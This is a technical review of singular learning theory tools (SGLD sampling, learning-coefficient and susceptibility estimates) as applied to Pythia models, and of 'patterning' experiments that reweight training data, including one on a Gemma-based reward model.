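The factor g also determines how quickly each weight settles. With g = 1, a chain of 5,500 steps gives a flat direction ample time to reach its full spread. With g = 0.01, the variance at the end of the chain would be only about 15% of its full value. A spring of strength 2,000 would limit the weight's movement about as much, and the data would outweigh such a spring only above a curvature of about 660. The nominal γ therefore doesn't measure how tightly a finite run holds each weight.

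Repeating the estimates with different sampler settings would show how much the settings matter. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) did this for LLCs by varying only the sampler settings on one trained model. The estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of γ, and the paper concludes that comparisons between models are meaningful only at fixed settings. The Pythia study kept γ fixed but raised nβ from 3 to 10 for its two largest models.

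### Whether the sampler reaches the posterior

No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples the localized posterior of a transformer correctly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the known convergence results make assumptions that neural networks typically violate. The paper also says that SGLD estimates of the LLC probably have a bias that depends on the step size and remains however long the chain runs.

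In a bowl-shaped direction we can calculate this bias. The sampler moves in finite steps and has no rule for rejecting bad ones, so the draws spread too widely. Their variance exceeds the correct value by a factor of

1 / (1 − ε(nβμ + γ)/4)

A direction's contribution to a susceptibility depends on the square of the variance, so the error is squared too. The settings for the small two-layer model, ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, give the following:

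| Curvature | Variance too large by a factor of | Contribution too large by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 33 |

If the token's loss curves equally in both directions, a direction of curvature 100 should count about a third as much as one of curvature 10, but with these errors it counts nearly eight times as much as the other. The chain diverges only when the curvature exceeds about 123, so a run can look stable while its estimates are badly wrong in the steepest directions. The step size for the Pythia models was a hundred times smaller, which should make this error small unless preconditioning greatly enlarges the steps.

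One remedy is to repeat the estimate with several step sizes. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* looked for a range in which the LLC estimate no longer depended on the step size ε, and chose its settings from that range. Another is to calculate how often an exact sampler would have accepted the proposed steps. Lau and colleagues did this for deep linear networks and found a group of runs with low acceptance rates, a sign of instability. In some of their experiments the chains diverged.

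The broadest comparison of samplers, *From Global to Local*, tests five on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning did best, which supports the choice of sampler for the Pythia models. The paper concludes that such samplers recover real information about the neighbourhood of the trained weights, even though nobody can prove that they explore the whole posterior correctly.

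The benchmark is a limited test of susceptibilities because its networks are much simpler than transformers and it scores a sampler on the learning coefficient, which depends on the average rise in a single loss. If a sampler spreads too widely in some directions and too narrowly in others, the errors could cancel in that average but still make the covariances with individual tokens wrong.

A similar benchmark for susceptibilities would need a model whose exact susceptibilities are known. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) may offer a suitable setting, because it studies susceptibilities around exact solutions, where the loss is zero and the centre of the posterior is therefore certainly a minimum. Its sampler also uses the gradient on all the data instead of a random batch, which removes one source of noise. Estimates from ordinary SGLD could be compared with results from this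 setting before anyone relies on such estimates in a language model.

### An outside test on Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues ran the most thorough outside test of this family of measurements. They tested whether the geometry of a component's loss agrees with the component's function, which they established by other means. They measured learning coefficients and related kinds of curvature, but didn't compute susceptibilities or cluster tokens. Their study is therefore relevant to the clusters only because both rely on the same sampler and theory.

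They first looked for the parts of Pythia-1B that match nested brackets, using interventions alone. They switched components off one at a time, restored them to see which combinations recovered the behaviour, and traced how information passed between them. This gave a circuit of 26 components in five stages. The early stages identify the tokens and track which brackets are open, later stages look up the bracket that has to be closed, and the last ones turn this into a prediction.

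A further intervention supports this account. Removing the directions that record the open brackets from the components that write them reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit is therefore a reasonable reference, at least for artificial strings of brackets.

#### How far the weights moved

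Next they checked whether SGLD stays near the trained network. They defined a region in which the altered model still behaves almost like the original. Its average divergence from the original predictions may not exceed 0.02 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), its accuracy may change by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix may move by more than half its typical weight. They tried settings from their own earlier sweep and then those of DevInterp, the software library that Snell and colleagues at Timaeus maintain for this kind of sampling:

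| Settings | Typical displacement, relative to the size of a weight | Bracket loss when all weights vary (originally 1.38) | Chains that ended in the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own sweep: γ from 0.012 to 0.1, nβ = 1.77 | 4.8 | 10.56 | 0 of 48 |
| Library: γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0.81 | 0 of 48 |
| Library: same, but ε = 0.0001 | 6.9 | 3.42 | 0 of 48 |
| Very strong spring: γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 48 of 48 |

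A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.83, so in the first row the sampler had erased nearly everything the network had learned. In the second row the loss fell below that of the trained model, because the sampler was fitting the small batch of bracket strings. At that step size, nearly all the LLC estimates were negative. Only an extremely strong spring kept the chains in the region, and then the loss had almost no influence on the draws. Ji and colleagues conclude that no choice of γ solves the problem and that the sampler must explicitly restrict its draws to the region.

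Some of this trouble comes from the task, because Pythia-1B was not trained to complete strings of brackets and had plenty of room to improve on them. On ordinary training text, which Timaeus uses for susceptibilities, the trained weights should be much closer to a minimum. The chains also ran for only 160 steps without preconditioning, so the results don't apply directly to the runs behind the clusters.

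But the size of the displacements is a concern for those runs too. With γ = 300, the spring alone lets each weight vary with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058. Judging by the displacements Ji and colleagues report, this is more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Pythia-1.4B has the same width, so its weights are probably about as large. If its chains reached their full spread, noise would have replaced most of a component in many draws.

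When only one head varies, the rest of the network may still work reasonably well. The chain in which all the weights vary is more worrying, because every column of the matrix uses its average, ⟨f⟩_all. If the network no longer works in those draws, we can learn little about the trained model from that average. The losses recorded during the run would show whether it still works, since a working language model has a much lower loss than a random one.

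#### Fisher information as a control

Ji and colleagues then measured the geometry inside the region where the network still works. They compared this with the Fisher information, here the matrix of curvatures of the divergence between the altered and original predictions, which describes the loss as a simple bowl and requires no SGLD. They evaluated the actual loss and the bowl on the same draws, so any difference had to come from features of the loss that curvature doesn't capture.

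When the random displacements were 2.5% of the size of a weight, the average loss was typically within 0.04% of the bowl's. Even with a strong preference for low loss, features beyond curvature typically accounted for about 0.03% of the LLC estimate. Within the region, the estimate was in effect a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold.

Singular learning theory is meant to capture more than curvature. A direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power should add 1/4 to the learning coefficient, rather than the 1/2 that a quadratic direction adds, and no curvature matrix can show this. In Pythia-1B, such effects were barely detectable at displacements small enough for the model to keep its predictions, but became noticeable at larger ones. At displacements of 40% of the size of a weight, the estimate for one early MLP exceeded the quadratic approximation's by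 44% at one checkpoint, although those sampling chains had left the region being measured.

The count also did not converge. In theory, the estimate should approach the learning coefficient as nβ grows. In Pythia-1B, lowering the threshold tenfold, and then tenfold again, raised the count about fourfold each time, because there is no gap between steep and flat directions. A reported LLC for a head in such a model therefore depends on the chosen threshold, and better sampling would not remove that dependence.

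#### Agreement with what the components do

On the artificial strings, the LLC estimates at the end of training agreed moderately well with the effects of switching components off, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across all 144 components. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. This second figure is less certain because the natural sample had 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the circuit had been identified only on artificial strings.

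These correlations come from perturbations scaled to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. When Ji and colleagues instead perturbed every weight with the same variance, as the spring does, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. This is encouraging for the usual form of the posterior, but the test used a standard deviation of 0.001, nearly sixty times smaller than the one γ = 300 allows.

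To test whether geometry and function develop together, they tracked all the components across the 154 checkpoints. Their main measure was the *Fisher trace*, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. For each component, they compared the change in Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in the effect of switching the component off, controlling for training step, weight size and the model's loss. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. A smaller panel of components gave 0.55 on both the original strings and a new set.

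Most of this agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares. Pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median effect of all components still gives a correlation of 0.50, while pairing it with the effect of a randomly chosen other component gives 0.26. In 82% of cases, a component's trace correlated more strongly with its own effect than with most other components' effects, so the trace carries some information specific to that component, but much less than the correlation of 0.51 suggests.

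Two other measures were more specific. The first was the curvature with respect to a component's *gain*, a number that scales its whole output up or down. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of switching the component off, but only 0.12 when paired with the model-wide median. The high correlation is somewhat expected, because turning the output down slightly is a small version of switching it off. The second measure, the count of constrained directions at a low threshold, had a correlation of 0.40 overall but only 0.09 for the 26 components of the bracket circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that these components mostly grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which raises a sum of curvatures but not a count.

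A component's geometry can also change because other parts of the network change. To separate the causes, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. Late in training, the Fisher trace typically rose because of changes in the earlier layers that feed the component. Changes in the component's own weights would have lowered the trace slightly. So a rising curve for a head doesn't show that the head itself has learned anything.

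The original SGLD estimates came from draws far outside the region. They correlated with the growth of the loss beyond the bowl (partial correlation 0.50) but not with the Fisher trace (−0.07). That growth was largely common to the whole model and didn't distinguish the components that match brackets. If the susceptibility chains also move far from the trained weights, their estimates could reflect the same growth, which would add to the large shared component in the response matrix.

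The evidence covers one model and one artificial task, but the comparison with Fisher information would be useful for susceptibilities too. One could replace the average loss and each token's loss with their bowl-shaped approximations, evaluate these on the existing draws, and cluster the results. If the clusters stayed the same, curvature and slope would account for them, and a method without sampling might work as well. Storing approximations for 780,000 tokens would be impractical, but a few thousand tokens from well-separated clusters would be enough for a first test.

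### Fewer clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M but only 241 to 358 in the larger Pythia models, even though a larger model presumably distinguishes at least as many kinds of prediction as a smaller one. They suggest three possible reasons: the weights are harder to sample in larger models, distances become noisier as the vectors get longer, and larger models respond to more patterns, which may blur the clusters together.

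Longer vectors can make groups of tokens harder to tell apart. Suppose two groups differ by two units in each of four columns, which adds 16 to the squared distance between them, and every column also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With the 32 columns of Pythia-14M, noise alone makes squared distances vary with a standard deviation of 16, as large as the difference between the groups. With the 410 columns of Pythia-1.4B, that standard deviation rises to 57, and the difference is much harder to see. Real noise is not independent between columns, but the problem could still be serious. Clustering the larger models again with random sets of 32 columns would test this explanation without any new sampling.

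Poor sampling is another plausible explanation. The number of draws stayed at 400 while the number of weights grew a hundredfold, and γ stayed at 300. Individual weights tend to be smaller in wider networks, so the same γ allows larger changes relative to their size. The sampler may therefore have disturbed the larger models more, which would be a problem with the settings rather than a limit of the method.

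The third explanation is the most interesting but the hardest to test. If a prediction depends on several patterns at once, its vector may lie between clusters, where an algorithm that looks for separate groups will miss it. Gordon and colleagues suggest *dictionary learning*, which describes each vector as a combination of a few shared directions, as sparse autoencoders do for activations. Until somebody tries it, the number of clusters is a poor measure of what a larger model has learned, because more patterns could produce either more clusters or fewer.

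Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the clusters from Pythia-14M remain clusters in larger models. They kept the members of each cluster, rebuilt the graph from the larger model's susceptibilities, and measured the conductance again. It was well below 1 in every model from 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, whereas random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1. Each model had its own chains, so the result can't be explained by chance in one set of draws.

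Random sets are an easy baseline to beat, however. A set of tokens in context that all have the next token `of` would probably have a conductance below 1 too, and many clusters have only one distinct next token. A fairer baseline would use random sets that match each cluster's mix of next tokens and its sources of text.

A cluster can also have a conductance below 1 even if the larger model no longer separates it from other clusters. If three clusters of equal size merged completely into one isolated group, about a third of each cluster's connections would stay inside it and two thirds would lead to the other two, giving a conductance of about 0.67. So the result shows that the members remain related, but the larger model may have lost the distinctions that made the clusters interesting, such as the one between two uses of an asterisk. Measuring the connections between such pairs of clusters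 would show whether it has.

The method can run on much larger models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimated susceptibilities in Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion weights, using a step size of 0.0000001. This does not show that the estimates are accurate at this size or that they would form clusters.

### Repeating the clustering

The robustness checks that Gordon and colleagues describe vary only the clustering settings, so they can't detect errors from the sampler. Baker and colleagues recovered the induction circuit in four training runs, which is better evidence that the estimates for the small model can be trusted, but their result concerns a broad split between heads, not hundreds of small clusters.

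The simplest check is to repeat the earlier comparison between two pairs of chains, using clusters instead of columns. One clusters the response matrix from each pair, finds the best match in one pair for each cluster in the other, and records the share of members the two clusters have in common. The clustering algorithm starts from random nodes, so it also needs to be run twice on the same matrix to measure how much disagreement comes from the algorithm alone.

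Repeating the measurement on Pythia-14M with different settings would take little extra computation, because the model needs far fewer sampling steps than Pythia-1.4B and far less computation per step. Runs with nβ at 1, 10 and 30, and with γ a few times higher and lower, should together take much less computation than a single run on the largest model. Clusters that appear in all these runs would be good candidates for further study. Those that appear only at nβ = 3 would more likely reflect the threshold that the settings impose.

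## Testing the measured sensitivities by changing the training data

A susceptibility is a prediction about what happens when the training data change, so researchers can test it by training a model on changed data. This test is more direct than looking at clusters, because errors that many tokens share can produce tidy clusters but are unlikely to produce correct predictions about a new training run.

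In *Patterning* (ICML 2026), Wang and Murfet start with the change they want in a model and use the response matrix to compute a data shift that should produce it, a method they call *patterning*.

### From a wanted change to a data shift

Let X be the response matrix before standardization, with one row per token in context and one column per observable. Let s list how much weight each token gains or loses. For a small shift, the posterior averages of the observables change by

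nβ · Xᵀs

Patterning chooses this change in advance and solves for the shift s. There are usually far more tokens than observables, so many shifts produce the same change. The *pseudo-inverse*, which extends the inverse to matrices that have none, gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. If no shift produces the exact change, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

Here is a made-up case with two heads and two data patterns, leaving out the factor nβ:

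| More weight on | Response of head 1 | Response of head 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern A | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Pattern B | 0.9 | 1.1 |

To raise both averages by 0.01, we give each pattern an extra 0.5% of the data. To raise head 1 by 0.01 and lower head 2 by the same amount, we add 5% to pattern A and take 5% from pattern B. The second change to the data is ten times larger because the heads respond so similarly.

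The second shift is also much more sensitive than the first to errors in the table. If we estimate the last entry as 1.0 instead of 1.1 and compute both shifts from that table, the first shift raises head 2 by 0.0107, which is 7% too much, and the second lowers it by 0.0169, which is 69% too much.

Real response matrices have the same problem, because most of their variance comes from a level common to all the heads. Elliott and Murfet point out that the pseudo-inverse amplifies the weakest patterns in the matrix, and recommend dropping or damping them. The changes that would separate one head from another are often among these patterns.

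### Preventing and speeding up induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the small two-layer transformer, where the second principal component links induction patterns to the induction circuit. When the desired change lies along a single component, the pseudo-inverse reweights tokens in proportion to their values on that component.

In practice they used a cruder rule. Tokens with values below −2 got a new weight in the training loss, tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the rest got something in between. In one medical abstract, the tokens with the most negative values were rare biological terms, but only from their second appearance onwards. Wang and Murfet trained four new models at each weight for up to about 20,000 steps:

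| Weight on the selected tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component (one model each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three | 2.16% |

They identified induction heads by their attention patterns, so this result doesn't depend on the sampler that produced the weights. Previous-token heads changed in a similar way. With a weight of 0, the average susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of their usual size. With weights of 2 and 4, these susceptibilities rose sooner but ended only slightly higher.

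As a side effect, setting the weight to 0 also changed the susceptibilities to word parts, word ends, numbers and opening brackets. Loss on the original data was lowest with the unmodified weighting and highest with a weight of 0.

The results went in the predicted direction, but anyone who knows that induction heads copy repeated sequences would have predicted the same. A program can find repeated pairs of tokens without using a model. Wang and Murfet do not report training with weights chosen by such a program, or with their own weights shuffled among the tokens, so we can't tell how much the susceptibilities added. Measuring enough susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

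They also don't compare the predicted and measured changes in each head's posterior average. In the 16-head matrix, the second component mostly contrasts the two layers, so the formula predicts opposite changes in layer 0 and layer 1, which attention scores can't confirm.

Two further experiments changed the text by hand. Replacing long runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the spacing fin in the UMAP plot. Replacing half of the closing braces with runs of up to 50 braces produced a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding delimiters. These experiments confirm that the susceptibility vectors reflect what the model learned from its data, but they don't test a shift computed with the pseudo-inverse.

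### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The next experiment used transformers that classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data contained no incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as `))((`. A model could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing a model on the missing strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that compares counts accepts them.

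Wang and Murfet measured whole-model susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings in 30 existing models. They compared the three models that best exemplified each rule and looked for strings to which the two groups responded very differently. The difference between the groups' responses is proportional to the pseudo-inverse solution only if the two lists of responses have the same sum of squares, so they treat it as an approximation.

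Two kinds of string stood out. An "almost nested" string is correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. An "almost equal" string has two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and the running count of closing parentheses exceeds that of opening ones for at least as much of the string as the reverse. The most extreme examples of the second kind were correctly nested, but Wang and Murfet chose slightly less extreme, incorrectly nested strings because these were easier to interpret.

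They then generated more strings of each kind, replaced part of the training data with them, and trained 100 models on each dataset. The average accuracy on the missing strings, where a high score means nesting, was:

| Training data | Average accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 | Mostly counting, some nesting |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 | All 100 models count |
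| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 | More models check nesting |

Both shifts worked in the intended direction, and the first result is very clear. Both rules classify the added strings correctly, so the change didn't come from showing the models the test answers.

The results only partly supported the explanation. According to singular learning theory, when two solutions have the same loss, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower LLC. The almost-nested strings raised the LLC of nesting models, as Wang and Murfet expected. They also expected the almost-equal strings to raise the LLC of counting models, but the LLC fell in all the models, and fell most in those that check nesting. The gap between the two rules still moved in the predicted direction, but for a different reason.

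They suggest that the shift may have been too large for a linear approximation. Another possible reason is that a susceptibility and the change in the LLC can have opposite signs, even for a tiny shift. In the earlier one-weight example with nβ = γ = 2, a token whose loss has no curvature (h = 0) has a positive susceptibility, but the estimated LLC falls at a rate of 0.125 as the token gets more weight.

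The retraining results may also have a simpler explanation. An almost-equal string is close to balanced, so a counting model has to count precisely, while a nesting model can often reject the string at the first unmatched closing parenthesis. Strings chosen because partly trained counting models misclassify them might work just as well.

### Reweighting the data of a 9B reward model

The largest test is *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, including both people who wrote the original patterning paper. It studies a *reward model*, which scores responses so that developers can train another model to produce better ones. This reward model was based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted responses.

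They measured this bias with the RM-Bench benchmark. In its Easy comparisons the better response is also longer or more formatted, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the worse response has the more elaborate style. The observables were the losses on these three groups, so the response matrix had three columns, none of which corresponded to a component of the network.

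The target was a higher loss on Easy, a lower loss on Normal and a much lower loss on Hard. The pseudo-inverse turned this into one weight per training pair. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs Wang and colleagues swapped the better and worse responses. A second version used fifteen losses, one for each difficulty in each of five subject areas. These are the accuracies after retraining, averaged over five runs:

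| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted for three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted for fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

The 14.2-point gain on Hard is large compared with its standard error of 1.2. The target included a loss of accuracy on Easy, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But Wang and colleagues chose the target and its strength by trying several, and they took both the target and the main test from RM-Bench. They also consulted the second benchmark, RewardBench 2, when choosing, so neither benchmark is a held-out test set.

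The fifteen-loss version allows a closer look at the predictions, because Wang and colleagues requested changes of different sizes in different areas:

| Area | Requested change | Easy accuracy, in points | Hard accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmless prompts that sound alarming | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |
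| Harmful prompts | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

The largest requested change was for code, which showed one of the smallest effects. An exact match was unlikely because the target was set in terms of losses rather than accuracies, and accuracy on harmful prompts had little room to rise. Even so, the method seems much better at choosing a direction than at predicting the size of each change.

In the most convincing test, Wang and colleagues changed the weights of a specific group of training examples and saw the effect they expected. Training with the three-loss target had lowered Easy accuracy on harmless prompts that sound alarming by 44.1 points. They suspected 2,112 training pairs, with an average weight of only 0.27, in which the worse response was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. When they reset those weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, while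 the gain on Hard stayed at 14.6.

They also tried weights based only on length. These overshot, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more. The susceptibilities therefore contributed something beyond a preference for short responses. They report no comparison with weights computed from gradients, although gradients predicted the effects of fine-tuning better than posterior covariances did in the Pythia-14M test by Kreer and colleagues.

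The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the susceptibility measurements, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours. As Wang and colleagues note, the result also suggests that the weights mostly describe the training pairs rather than details of the one network used for the measurements.

### From a posterior to a training run

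The theory describes how a posterior around fixed weights responds to an infinitesimal shift in the training data. These experiments used large shifts and trained new models, so neither a success nor a failure tests the theory cleanly.

The formula can be inaccurate for large shifts even when no training is involved. In the earlier example of a posterior with two weight settings, it was accurate for a shift of 0.01. For a shift of 0.5, it gives an average φ of 0.05, which is impossible because φ is at least 0.1 at both settings. The exact answer is about 0.109. The formula still gets the direction of the change right, and Wang and colleagues describe their results the same way. At their settings, the requested changes were about as large as the losses, and they acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why the direction remained useful.

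A second difference is that gradient training doesn't draw networks from a posterior. Wang and Murfet treat the connection between the two as a hypothesis with some support. For the bracket models, with 200,000 training examples, the leading term of the theory implies that an LLC difference of 0.5 changes the odds between two equally accurate solutions by a factor of about 450. Ordinary training nevertheless produced both rules. Either the rules' LLCs are very close, or smaller terms in the formula matter, or training often settles on a solution that is rare under the posterior.

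The induction experiment also used susceptibilities from an already trained model to weight the training data from the first step of new runs. The theory doesn't guarantee that a finished circuit's response predicts how the circuit forms, but the experiment suggests that it can, at least when the circuit forms from training on the same kind of text it helps predict.

Finally, the posterior average and the trained weights can respond to different properties of a token. In the one-weight example, suppose the average loss is v²/2 and we give a token 1% of the data. Training moves the weight by about −0.02 if the slope of the token's loss is 2, and not at all if the slope is 0. The susceptibility is the same in both cases because it depends only on curvature. Even a perfectly accurate susceptibility could therefore be a poor guide to how training will change a component.

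This problem is smaller for the reward model, because its observables are losses on other examples, which generally have a nonzero gradient at the trained weights. Elliott and Murfet show that the leading term for such observables is the gradient-based classical influence function. The reward-model study's success is therefore mainly evidence for the gradient part of the covariance. The vectors used to cluster tokens have the average loss as their observable, and the gradient part largely cancels at a minimum of that loss.

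### Testing a single cluster

None of these experiments changed the weight of any cluster that Gordon and colleagues found in Pythia-14M. The induction experiment tested one broad direction in the response matrix, and the bracket experiment compared two kinds of whole model. The reward-model study came closest by resetting the weights of the refusal pairs, but a text search had defined that group. The spacing fin is also a fairly narrow group, but Wang and Murfet studied the UMAP plot to choose the edit that broke it up.

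A test on a cluster could start without retraining. One would give slightly more weight to a cluster of multiplication signs in the data, sample again around the same trained parameters, and compare the change in each component's average with the prediction. Repeating this with larger shifts would show where the linear formula stops working. If the predictions failed even for small shifts, the estimates would be wrong, since this test involves no gradient training.

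A second test would continue training with extra weight on a random half of the cluster and measure the loss on the other half. The control would be multiplication signs outside the cluster with similar contexts and losses. If the cluster reflects a mechanism its members share, loss should fall more on the other half than on the control. Pythia-14M is small enough to repeat this for dozens of clusters, and the same test could be used on groups based on gradients.
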